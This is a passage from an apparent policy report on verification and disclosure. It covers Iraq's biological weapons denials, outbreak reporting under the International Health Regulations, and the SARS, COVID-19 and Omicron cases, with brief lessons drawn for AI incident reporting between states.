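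The United States was also badly wrong in the 1980s when it accused Moscow of supplying toxins for "yellow rain" attacks in Southeast Asia. The yellow samples turned out to be bee droppings. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomats who said the United States had omitted from its own declarations biodefence work that the press revealed in 2001.

### Iraq's denials

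Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it when it lost the Gulf War in early 1991. On 3 April the Security Council ordered it to declare all its chemical and biological weapons within 15 days and to let inspectors oversee their destruction. On 18 April Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme. When the first biological inspectors arrived in August, officials admitted to some military research but described it as defensive. They presented Al Hakam, a large isolated plant southwest of Baghdad, as an animal feed factory.

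The UNSCOM inspectors had powers that no ordinary treaty grants. They could go anywhere without Iraq's consent, take samples, remove documents and fly surveillance aircraft over the country. Iraq also had a strong reason to satisfy them, because the Security Council had made lifting the oil embargo depend on their findings. Iraq still kept up its denial for more than four years.

### How the imports exposed the programme

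UNSCOM broke it largely by accounting for growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories and factories grow bacteria. The method, known as a material balance, compares what came into a country with everything that is known to have happened to it:

*U* = *I* − *C* − *S* − *D*

In the inspectors' rough calculation, *U* is the unexplained amount, *I* is imports, *C* is documented consumption, *S* is the stock they can weigh, and *D* is provable destruction.

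1. They established imports from foreign suppliers and governments, whose records Iraq could not alter. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of medium in the late 1980s, most of it in 1988.
2. They estimated legitimate need. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase would have lasted nearly two centuries, and medium keeps for about five years.
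3. They subtracted what they could find or trace, about 22 tonnes. That left 17 tonnes unexplained.
4. They tested Iraq's explanation for the gap. Officials said that someone had ordered too much by mistake, and that rioters had destroyed the rest at provincial depots after the war. But hospitals buy medium in packs of up to a kilogram, because it spoils once opened, and this had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, which suit a factory.
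5. They looked for somewhere that could have used it. Al Hakam had the fermenters.

In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that there was a high risk that Iraq had used the missing 17 tonnes for a forbidden purpose. The loss alone did not prove this, since a chaotic ministry can lose things in a war, but Iraq's innocent explanation fitted poorly with the quantity, the packaging and the equipment. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk at Al Hakam, but denied ever putting them into weapons.

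That second denial lasted about six weeks. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in early August. Iraq's government, apparently afraid of what he would reveal, blamed him for the concealment and led inspectors to a large cache of documents on his chicken farm. It then admitted filling more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. The growth medium had revealed that Iraq produced biological agents, but not what it did with them. The inspectors needed an insider to learn that, as Britain and the United States had with the Soviet Union.

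A material balance works only if the forbidden activity uses up something that leaves records elsewhere. Training a frontier AI model requires advanced chips, which have sellers and serial numbers, but copying a finished model uses up almost nothing.

### A true denial that few believed

Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991. It had done so in secret, without inspectors and with few usable records, to hide that the weapons had existed. The destruction was real, but *D* in the formula stayed close to zero because nobody could prove it. Whatever Iraq had destroyed remained in *U*, and nobody could distinguish it from a hidden stockpile.

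The inspectors left in 1998, and a successor body began work in Iraq in November 2002. On 7 December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages that again denied having any banned weapons. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had given no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax. The new declaration also omitted about 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, enough to make some 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. Blix did not claim that the anthrax existed. His teams carried out more than 700 inspections and found no sign of a revived programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March.

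The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found chemical munitions from before 1991 but no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, so Iraq's denial had been largely true.

It failed to persuade partly because Iraq would have issued it in either case. The effect of a denial on a careful reader can be written as

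odds of weapons after the denial = odds before × *P*(denial if weapons exist) / *P*(denial if none exist)

From 1991 to 1995 Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme while hiding one, so a later denial was almost certain whether or not it still had weapons. A reader who thought a stockpile 80% likely before the declaration therefore had little reason to change that estimate. To persuade such a reader, Iraq needed to do something that a cheat could not easily copy, such as destroying the weapons in front of inspectors, but by 2003 it had none left to destroy. A government that secretly deleted a dangerous AI model would have the same problem, with even less physical evidence to show.

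Governments' expectations also affected how they read Iraq's declarations. In August 1995 Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. Western governments often cited his defection as proof that Iraq lied, but seldom mentioned this statement. Perfect records would have made the case for war harder to argue, but they might not have stopped the invasion, since some officials in Washington wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

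Some Iraqis also withheld evidence from the inspectors because they feared Saddam. Rihab Taha, who had led the biological work, told American investigators after the war that her staff had dumped anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991. They had not dared to tell the UN because Saddam might have found out where they dumped it.

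## Outbreak notifications under the International Health Regulations

Outbreak reports ought to be easier to trust than what the Soviet Union and Iraq said about their weapons programmes. Those governments lied about programmes they had planned and built, whereas most outbreaks are unplanned, and a government that reports one may lose trade and tourists but isn't confessing to a crime. The duty to report outbreaks is also firmer than the duty to file biological returns. The International Health Regulations (IHR) legally oblige 196 states to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about events that could become international health emergencies. WHO's members adopted the current rules in 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

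### From the clinic to WHO

A notification goes through four steps.

1. A clinic, laboratory or local health office notices more illness or death than it would expect. It passes what it knows up the chain at once.
2. National officials assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours.
3. They apply a test in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which has four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. Smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza skip the questions, and a single case is enough.
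4. The national focal point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour, sends the notification within 24 hours of the assessment.

The time that WHO waits for the news is therefore a sum of three delays:

*L* = *D* + *A* + *N*

*D* runs from the first case until national officials hear of the outbreak, *A* from then until they finish assessing it, and *N* from the assessment until they notify WHO. The 24-hour limit applies only to *N*. *A* may last up to 48 hours, and *D* has no limit. In the largest study of outbreak delays, it took a median of 20 days for anyone to discover an outbreak. A state with that detection delay could take 48 hours to assess the outbreak and another 24 to notify WHO, on about day 23, and still meet every deadline.

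Outsiders will also struggle to prove that a state missed the 24-hour limit, because only its own officials know when they finished the assessment. The officials also have some freedom over the result, because "serious" and "unexpected" are matters of judgement. The prospect of trade restrictions counts as a reason to notify WHO, but it is also the main reason an official might prefer to answer no to the question about trade.

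An AI agreement that counted its reporting deadline from "assessment" would have the same weakness. In the Hugging Face break-in, the countdown could have started weeks after OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs.

### Rumours and requests

The 1969 regulations relied on what governments chose to tell WHO. The 2005 revision allowed WHO to also use other sources, such as news reports, doctors' networks and laboratories. When WHO hears of a possible emergency this way, it has to ask the state concerned to verify the report. Within 24 hours, the state must acknowledge the request and supply whatever public health information it has. If the state refuses to cooperate, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the danger justifies it.

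The revision partly wrote existing practice into law. WHO had been collecting and checking rumours of outbreaks since 1997 (WHO, 2020), but the revision gave states a new legal duty to answer its enquiries.

The screening now happens on a large scale. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which acts as WHO's office for the Americas, gives figures for July 2023 to July 2024 in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024). Staff used two automated systems to screen about 2.27 million articles, picked out 1,999 possible signals, and judged that 35 of them needed an answer from a government.

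"Verification" means something weaker here than in arms control. WHO asks the government whether a rumour is true, and the government controls most of the evidence. A state that wanted to hide an outbreak could deny it, and WHO has no right to send inspectors.

Still, the government's answer is often needed, because many alarms turn out to be false. Of the 1,988 events that WHO recorded in the Americas between 2001 and 2019, it eventually classed 30% as no outbreak and another 13% as posing no international risk. Worldwide, it marked 341 of 6,859 events, or 5%, as "unverifiable", meaning the authorities never supplied enough information to reach a conclusion. That rate is low, though the true figure is probably somewhat higher, because WHO's African office does not log every request it sends.

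### Who tells WHO first

WHO records whether the first news of each event came from the government or another source. The table covers confirmed events in the three regions that publish joint figures.

| Region | Government was first source, 2001–2019 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 614 of 1,091 (56%) | 50 of 76 (66%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| Europe | 267 of 609 (44%) | 28 of 38 (74%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
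| Africa | 288 of 1,583 (18%) | 2 of 114 (2%) | 8 of 103 (8%) |

In the Americas and Europe, WHO heard of roughly half of confirmed events from a source other than the government. These long-run averages include six years before focal points existed. The share reported by governments rose in both regions after 2007 and levelled off around 2014.

The African figures are a poor measure of how open governments are, because governments there usually report to the WHO office in their own country, and the regional database then lists that office as the source.

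Even in the other two regions, the share depends on WHO's speed as well as governments' openness. A ministry that reports an outbreak on the third day counts as the first source if WHO's screeners find the news on the fourth day, but not if they find it on the second. WHO attributes part of Europe's drop in 2019 to its own improved monitoring. The share can therefore fall without any change in how governments behave.

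More recent figures from the Americas look better. PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2021) reports that national authorities were the first source for 51 of 73 events (70%) in the year to June 2021, excluding COVID-19. In the year to July 2024, they were the first source for 133 of 169 (79%). Focal points supplied 104 of those 133, and other government offices the rest. These counts include false alarms, which the table leaves out, so the improvement since 2019 may be smaller than it seems.

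Both sets of figures show how often outsiders reported outbreaks before the government did, but neither includes outbreaks that the government missed or kept quiet and the press never noticed.

### How fast states answer

WHO's requests come closer to testing state behaviour, because both the request and the reply are dated. The table shows how many replies arrived within 24 hours.

| Year | Americas | Europe |
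|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 of 37 (38%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 2018 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| 2019 | 20 of 47 (43%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |

Over the three years combined, states in the Americas met the deadline for 40% of requests, and European states met it for 78%. The African office recorded too few requests to calculate a rate.

The apparent upward trends are weak. Europe had already reached 89% in 2016 (WHO, 2018). With only 12 requests in 2018, two more prompt answers would have raised that year's figure to 83%. In the Americas, the rate fell from 52% in 2015 to 28% in 2016, and WHO later lowered the 2017 figure from 38% to 34%.

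The rates may slightly understate how often governments comply, because WHO counts a reply only if it contains enough information to judge the risk. A focal point that acknowledged the request at once but had no further information would have met its legal duty and still been counted as late.

That can't explain most of the delay, though. In 2019, 22 of the 47 requests in the Americas took more than 48 hours to answer, and two got no answer. Only three were answered in 24 to 48 hours. If focal points had needed only a few more hours to collect the facts, more of the late replies would have come on the second day.

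The focal points are also easy to reach. PAHO tests them regularly, and in the second test of 2019 it reached more than 90% of them both by email and by phone. PAHO reports that in a December 2024 test, 32 of the 35 answered an email within 24 hours, 24 of them within the first hour. One official can answer a test email, but answering a question about a suspected outbreak may require a laboratory result, a call to a distant province and a minister's permission. The delay probably arises in one or more of those steps, but the figures don't show how much of it is due to limited capacity and how much to unwillingness to answer.

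PAHO's later reports give less detail. In the year to June 2021, it sent 12 requests on matters other than COVID-19. States answered eight, with a median response time of a day and a half and a maximum of 28 days. The other four had gone unanswered for seven months or more when PAHO published its report. In the year to July 2024, states answered 31 of 35 requests, but the published total doesn't show how many replies met the 24-hour deadline.

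PAHO lists the 2023–24 requests by country, and the four that went unanswered were all sent to Venezuela or Cuba. Venezuela answered none of its three requests, and Cuba answered two of its three. The other 13 countries answered every request they received, including all seven sent to Mexico. These countries included Bolivia, Honduras and Paraguay, which are not rich, so poverty alone probably doesn't explain the failures.

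The same two countries, Venezuela and Cuba, look much better in the yearly self-assessments that each state sends WHO under the Regulations, rating its own ability to detect and handle outbreaks. Venezuela filed one every year from 2011 to 2023. Cuba gave itself 100% for surveillance in 2023 and 93% for the work of its focal point. Haiti, where violence was disrupting access to health care, also claimed 100% for surveillance, the same score as Canada and the United States. All 35 states in the region filed that year, but few readers would take the Haitian score at face value. PAHO had already noted the "actual or apparent" paradox that states with high scores generally coped badly with COVID-19.

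This suggests that, for an AI scheme, a government's response to a dated question could be a better measure of its openness than a form it fills in about itself. WHO can ask such questions only because it hears rumours of outbreaks. An AI body would also need to hear rumours, from researchers, companies that suffer attacks, or the press.

### Delay in detection and delay in disclosure

Most research on how quickly outbreaks are reported builds on a 2010 study by Chan and colleagues. They took 281 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009 from WHO's public bulletin, *Disease Outbreak News*, leaving out seasonal and endemic diseases, single cases, food poisoning and deliberate releases. For each outbreak, they looked for the dates of the first symptoms or hospital visit, its discovery, and the first public report. Outbreaks took a median of 23 days to discover and 32 days to reach the public. The delay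 before discovery shrank by an average of 7.3% a year and the delay before publication by 6.2%.

One of the researchers later said in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* that the median time to discover an outbreak had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 days in 2008. The researcher cautioned that nobody had yet proved that faster detection led to better outcomes.

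*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) added 66 outbreaks from 2010–2014 to the earlier data. Over the whole period, the median time was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. Time to discovery improved by an average of 5.5% a year, but time to public communication improved by only 2.5%. Because these averages include the earlier period of faster improvement, progress after 2009 must have been slower still, especially in telling the public.

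Kluberg and colleagues also sorted the outbreaks into four groups by how democratic the country was at the time.

| Group of countries | Median days to discovery | Median days to public report |
|---|---|---|
| Most democratic | 17 | 23 |
| Second group | 23.5 | 32 |
| Third group | 35 | 47 |
| Least democratic | 10 | 32.5 |

Outbreaks in the least democratic countries were detected fastest, yet took about as long to reach the public as those in the second group. The gap between the median time to detection and the median time to public disclosure was 22.5 days in the least democratic group and 6 days in the most democratic. This is what one would expect if authoritarian governments found outbreaks quickly and then delayed announcing them.

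The evidence for that reading is suggestive at best. The true median time to discovery in the least democratic group could be anywhere from 4 to 22 days. The difference between two medians is also not the typical gap for a single outbreak. The groups may have had different diseases, some of which are easier to spot. Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across the groups. A government can also notify WHO in confidence long before anyone tells the public, so a late public report does not prove a late notification.

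Africa has better data on notification itself. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) found 296 confirmed disease outbreaks in WHO's regional database for 2017 to 2019. It measured detection time from the first patient's symptoms to the day national authorities heard of the outbreak, and notification time from that day to the first report to WHO. In the notation above, the first interval is *D* and the second is *A* + *N*.

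| Year the outbreak began | Median days to detection | Median days from detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

Authorities heard of outbreaks much sooner but took longer to report them. Both changes remained after adjustment for the type of disease, national income, health spending and other factors. The Regulations allow two days for assessment and one for notification, but authorities took four days or more for at least half of the outbreaks in 2019.

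Governments may have waited longer without having become more secretive. An official who hears of an outbreak on day 4 has fewer cases and test results to go on than one who hears on day 14, and may reasonably need longer to judge it. If so, some of the time saved in *D* was added to *A*. The medians for the two stages added up to about 15 days in 2017 and 8 days in 2019, so WHO was probably still hearing of outbreaks earlier overall.

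Lack of money doesn't explain the slower notifications well either. Impouma and colleagues found no significant link between the time to notification and a country's income or health spending. Countries notified WHO of viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola after a median of one day, compared with three days for waterborne and foodborne diseases. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean officials move faster when a disease is plainly alarming.

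The researchers recommended more training for focal points. Training might help, but the study did not test whether it would.

Missing records limit these results. Only 62% of the outbreaks had the dates needed to measure detection, and 78% had the dates needed to measure notification. Every study here also covers only outbreaks that WHO eventually learned about. An outbreak that a government successfully hid would not appear in the data, so the true delays are presumably longer than the published ones, and the bias is worst for the least honest states.

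### A clock that starts at the first case

Public health specialists have proposed a target called 7-1-7, which sets a time limit for the part of the delay that the Regulations don't cover. Under the target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, tell the health authorities responsible for acting on it within one day, and complete early response measures within another seven days. The one-day notification goes to the country's own authorities and not necessarily to WHO, so a state could meet the target and still conceal an outbreak from its neighbours.

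The African figures give a rough idea of how often countries would have detected outbreaks within a seven-day limit. In 2017, the quickest quarter of outbreaks took six days or less to detect and the median was 14 days, so between about a quarter and a half met the limit. In 2019, the median was four days and the slowest quarter took 11 days or more, so between about a half and three-quarters met it.

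Reviews against the 7-1-7 target are voluntary. In PAHO's list of reviews up to July 2024, only one of 35 states, Costa Rica, has one. A government carrying out a review must also work backwards to date the first case itself, so it could improve its score by choosing a later date. Independent investigators can sometimes correct the date, but rarely while it still matters to other countries.

### Rules, laboratories or the internet

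Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the Regulations took effect. Afterwards, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day. Public communication about an outbreak became 18% more likely, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

They then repeated the comparison with other dates as the dividing line. The effect on discovery was largest for June 2005, two years before the rules came into force. If the rules alone had caused the improvement, the break should have come in 2007 or later. The earlier date fits other causes just as well, such as the alarm after SARS in 2003 and the spread of the internet. But the rules may still have had some influence, because WHO's members adopted them in May 2005 and some governments may have prepared early.

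Better laboratories are one alternative explanation. According to *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*, China's influenza network grew from 63 laboratories in 2005 to 441 in 2009. Laboratory speed can matter even when governments are open with one another. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, estimates that faster testing of samples from California might have brought the global alert forward by about a week. However, the effects of better laboratories and of the Regulations are not fully separate, because the Regulations require every state to build up its ability to detect disease.

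The internet affected both how quickly outbreaks were reported and how researchers measured the delay. Local news that once stayed in one province now reaches screeners abroad within hours, so a government gains less by staying silent. Kluberg and colleagues cite an earlier study that linked a freer press and wider internet use to shorter reporting delays. But they dated each outbreak's discovery by the earliest trace they could find, including items on three online alert services. As more local news went online, earlier traces became easier to find, so the measured delay would have shrunk somewhat even if no official had learned of an outbreak any sooner.

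Nobody has separated these causes, and existing data probably wouldn't allow it. The clearest gains are in detection, which better laboratories and online news would speed up whatever governments wanted. The 24-hour rule governs how quickly states disclose what they know, and the evidence that this improved is much weaker. The rules probably did more by giving WHO the right to ask questions than by setting a deadline that outsiders can hardly check.

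### The 2024 amendments

WHO's members amended the Regulations on 1 June 2024, after COVID-19 had exposed their weaknesses. The amendments change 28 of the 66 articles and six of the nine annexes, PAHO reports. They create a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and commit states to solidarity and equity, with a mechanism to coordinate funding. Each state must also have a "National IHR Authority" to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. Such a body may help where a focal point is a small office with little power over other ministries.

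The amendments do little about late or missing notifications. The 24-hour deadline still starts only once a state has assessed the event. A new committee of member states will oversee how states apply the rules, but it can only advise and assist. In 2020 WHO wrote that no effective enforcement mechanisms existed and called for some. Negotiators disagreed sharply over compliance, and states that expect to be accused of breaking the rules have a reason to prefer a committee without enforcement powers.

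The amended text has been in force since 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 states, according to PAHO. An earlier version still applies to the other 14. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026, and Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too. Leaving WHO doesn't clearly end a state's duty to notify, because the Regulations allow non-members to take part. But the two countries were among the more useful participants in the Americas. In the year to July 2024, they accounted for 30 of the region's 169 recorded events and answered all seven requests PAHO sent them.

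## What SARS, COVID-19 and Omicron show about the cost of reporting

Reporting an outbreak can cost a country more than the disease does. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) reports that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work.

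Under the International Health Regulations, states responding to an outbreak elsewhere should not restrict trade and travel more than they need to, but many do. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop found in *Provoking Barriers* (2017) that close to a quarter of states put up barriers during the 2009 influenza pandemic and again during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Governments cannot credibly promise in advance to avoid excessive restrictions, so a state that discovers an outbreak has a reason to hide it.

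### SARS, 2002–03

China's health ministry told WHO about SARS on 11 February 2003. It reported 300 cases and five deaths, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002, 87 days before that report, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

It is unclear how long the ministry itself had known. Malani and Laxminarayan write that the southern province of Guangdong reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia to Beijing in November. That seems early for an outbreak that had barely started, and Yanzhong Huang, a political scientist who studies Chinese health policy, writes that the ministry knew of it by 20 January. Beijing kept the news from WHO for more than ten weeks by the first account, or about three by the second. Either way, it broke no international rule, because the regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

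The later delays are easier to attribute. Chinese scientists had evidence of a new coronavirus in February, but the government kept WHO's teams out of Guangdong until early April, and WHO could not confirm the cause until mid-April. In late February, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the virus abroad. SARS infected about 8,000 people and killed more than 800. Malani and Laxminarayan think earlier reporting could have saved "many hundreds" of lives, which would be a large share of those lost.

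Beijing's figures were wrong too. On 3 April the health minister said that the city had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then told journalists that a single army hospital had 60. On 20 April the government raised the city's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed both the minister and the mayor. The ministry may not have known the full number, because the civilian health authorities had no authority over army hospitals, but it had announced its low count with confidence.

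### COVID-19, 2019–20

The early weeks of COVID-19 are better documented. The main outside account is *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request. China's own account is in two government white papers. The first, from 2020, includes a chronology that *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises. The second is the State Council Information Office's *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025).

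| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2019 | The first reported patient falls ill in Wuhan |
| 27 December | A Wuhan hospital reports several unexplained pneumonia cases to its district disease control centre |
| 30 December | The city's health commission sends two urgent notices to hospitals |
| 31 December | The commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases, and WHO's office in China notices it |
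| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus |
| 3 January | Chinese officials brief WHO |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 12 January | China sends WHO the genome |
| 20 January | National television confirms that the disease spreads between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down, with 581 cases and 17 deaths reported |

The 19 days between the first illness and the hospital's report seem mostly due to honest uncertainty. Early cases resembled ordinary pneumonia, and doctors became suspicious when patients did not respond to the usual treatment. The Panel credits Wuhan's clinicians and laboratory staff with investigating quickly. News then took only four days to reach the public.

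Accounts differ on how WHO learned of the cases. Ge (2023) writes in *Empowered by Information* that China reported them proactively at the end of 2019. According to the Panel's chronology, WHO staff found the city's public bulletin and news reports, then asked China for more information. The Panel's version is more convincing, partly because the 2025 white paper dates the start of China's regular updates to WHO to 3 January and mentions no earlier notification. WHO dates its formal request to 1 January, so China took about two days to answer, although the Regulations allow only one.

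The government submitted the sequence to WHO ten days after the institute had produced it, and this delay is harder to excuse. Some checking was reasonable, but other countries needed the genome to develop tests. The Chinese magazine Caixin reported in February 2020 that the National Health Commission had ordered laboratories on 3 January not to publish anything about the disease. If so, the delay was a national decision. The white paper starts its account of the virus on 8 January, when China "identified the pathogen", which makes the delay look like four days.

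It is hard to tell whether the statements on how the disease spread were meant to express uncertainty or to reassure. Around 11 January, the Wuhan commission stated that there was no evidence of transmission between people, and a member of the expert team from Beijing called the spread "controlled", according to *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*. Yet a substantial minority of the early patients had no known link to the seafood market that officials suspected. It was fair to say that transmission between people had not been proven, but the lack of proof was a poor reason for calm. WHO continued to report a lack of definitive evidence until 19 January.

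Local politics may have played a part. Think Global Health, an online magazine, argues that local officials misinformed the central government by playing down both SARS and COVID-19, probably to protect the economy and avoid disrupting political meetings. Wuhan and Hubei province held their yearly legislative sessions between 6 and 17 January 2020, and Wuhan's published count stayed at 41 cases for several days in that period. But Beijing shares the blame. Wuhan's mayor told state television on 27 January that a local official could release such information only with authorisation, and the national government had its own experts in the city from 31 December.

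The Panel's interim report spread the responsibility in the same way, concluding that "local and national health authorities in China" could have acted more forcefully, as quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. The Panel's later account adds that information about cases came out too slowly and that some duties to share it were too vague.

China rejects the criticism. The 2025 white paper says that the country met its obligations under the Regulations "fully, timely and effectively" and that the search for the virus's origins on Chinese soil has ended. Four months earlier, UN News (2024) reported that WHO was still asking China to "share data and access". Outsiders cannot inspect the internal records that would show what each office knew in the first weeks of January.

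### Omicron, November 2021

Southern Africa's experience with Omicron, a fast-spreading variant of the COVID-19 virus, shows how prompt reporting can harm the countries that do it. The earliest infection known at the time was found in a sample taken on 9 November 2021. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa recognised the new variant about two weeks later. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day.

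Britain announced a ban that evening and stopped flights from six southern African countries at noon the next day. The United States announced travel restrictions on eight countries on the 26th, and European Union members also agreed to suspend flights. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at sequencing.

The complaint was partly justified. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report, so the variant was already in Europe. Britain dropped its travel list in mid-December and the United States lifted its restrictions at the end of the month, when Omicron was spreading fast in both. The governments had some reason to impose the bans, since they knew little about the variant and hoped to gain time. But the bans hurt the countries that had looked hardest for new variants. A country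 that tests AI models more thoroughly than its neighbours would run a similar risk, because it would have a larger number of dangerous capabilities to report.

South African scientists nevertheless reported two further variants, BA.4 and BA.5, in 2022. Their habit of publishing sequences openly probably helped, and by then few governments still responded to new variants with travel bans.

### How much unwillingness delays reports

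Worsnop's *Concealing Disease*, a study of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found that unwillingness as well as inability delayed reports. Even after Worsnop controlled for states' capacity to detect an outbreak, those especially vulnerable to trade or travel barriers tended to report later, as did those with stronger political opposition at home (summarized in Talwar, Katz and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*).

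The study drew on outbreak records that Kluberg and colleagues had updated to 2014. More than half of the 347 outbreaks were in Africa, and 93 were cholera, the disease over which Peru lost its food exports. The records include dates but not motives, so Worsnop had to infer unwillingness from the kind of state that reported late. If the study's measure of capacity misses some weakness that vulnerable states share, such as poor laboratories outside the capital, that weakness will look like unwillingness. The records also omit outbreaks that states successfully hid, which probably makes unwillingness look less important than it is.

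The result on political opposition is surprising because, in Kluberg and colleagues' figures, the most democratic countries had the shortest gap between detection and disclosure. Both could be true, since a free press makes news harder to suppress, but a government facing strong opponents has more to lose from bad news.

Officials' accounts support Worsnop's conclusion. In surveys and interviews described by Talwar and colleagues, people connected to the national focal points named weak surveillance as a major obstacle, but they also cited fear of damage to tourism and trade, and "political challenges".

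The best evidence that incentives change behaviour comes from meningitis. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani compared two events, one that discouraged African governments from reporting the disease and one that encouraged them to report it. After an outbreak at the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. A country that reported meningitis risked having its pilgrims singled out. From 1996, an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

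The study tracked how many of 54 countries reported any cases each year. Under the Saudi rule, an extra 5% of countries (two to three) stopped reporting each year compared with the trend before 1988. In the vaccine years the trend turned upwards, by about 6% of countries a year. Reporting of measles, which neither policy covered, did not change significantly.

The evidence is stronger for the reward than for the deterrent. With measles as the comparison, the estimated fall shrank from 5.0 to 3.4 percentage points and became only weakly significant, while the estimated rise grew slightly, from 6.2 to 6.6. The fall was also larger in Muslim countries, as expected if the pilgrimage caused it, but the comparison group contained only six countries.

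Reporting fell most outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries where epidemics are common, and this pattern fits concealment better. Neighbouring countries could more plausibly claim to have no epidemics than countries with a long history of them.

The vaccine programme also brought a standard reporting method, which may explain part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that better methods should have helped most inside the belt, whereas the increase was larger outside it. They caution, however, that an observational study cannot prove the cause. The additional reports may also not be more accurate, because a government that wants free vaccine has a motive to exaggerate. The programme guarded against this by requiring weekly case numbers above a set threshold.

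### A model of the choice

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how these incentives fit together. Suppose a government knows about an outbreak. If it reports, it loses *T* in trade and travel but receives aid worth *A*. If it stays silent, there is a chance *q* that others find out, and it then loses *T* anyway and pays a penalty *S* for hiding the outbreak. It reports when reporting costs less than silence:

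*T* − *A* < *q*(*T* + *S*)

Dividing both sides by *T* + *S* gives the chance of discovery above which the state reports. With *T* = 100, *A* = 20 and *S* = 50, that chance is 80/150, or about 0.53.

| Case | *T* | *A* | *S* | Reports if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 50 | 0.53 |
| More aid | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Larger penalty | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Milder reaction from other states | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0.30 |
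| No penalty | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| No aid and no penalty | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Without aid or a penalty, a government never does worse by staying silent than by reporting, because the worst outcome of silence is the same loss that reporting would bring. A unit of aid lowers the threshold more than a unit of penalty does, because the government is sure to receive the aid if it reports but faces the penalty only if it is caught. Starting from 0.53, the threshold falls to 0.40 with either an extra 20 of aid or an extra 50 of penalty.

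The threat of a penalty may not be believable either. Malani and Laxminarayan note that WHO has no power to impose one, and that other states would find it hard to punish a country in the middle of an epidemic, so a realistic *S* may be close to zero. For an AI incident, aid might mean help with closing a security hole, which would be worth little to the United States or China. A scheme that covered those two countries would have to rely more on discovery and on a mild response to honest reports.

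Better outside detection raises *q* without changing the threshold. With the starting values, a government that expects a 40% chance of discovery stays silent, because its expected loss is 60 from silence and 80 from reporting. If rumour screening raises the chance to 60%, the expected loss from silence rises to 90 and the government reports.

Ge looked for this effect after the 2005 revision let WHO share news of an outbreak without the government's consent. Countries with weak ties to the United States and its allies, which could expect harsher border restrictions, began to appear more often in WHO's bulletin relative to countries with close ties. This fits the model, but the bulletin carries only outbreaks that the government has confirmed, and entries could also rise because of better laboratories or more disease. Ge did not find the same increase among countries with weak ties to China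 or Russia, so the effect depended on which countries might impose the restrictions.

Malani and Laxminarayan's formal model is less optimistic about detection. Their government first decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks, and only then whether to report what it finds. In the basic version nobody else can discover the outbreak, so the government weighs trade losses against the harm that foreign medical help would prevent. With *T* again for the trade loss, it reports if

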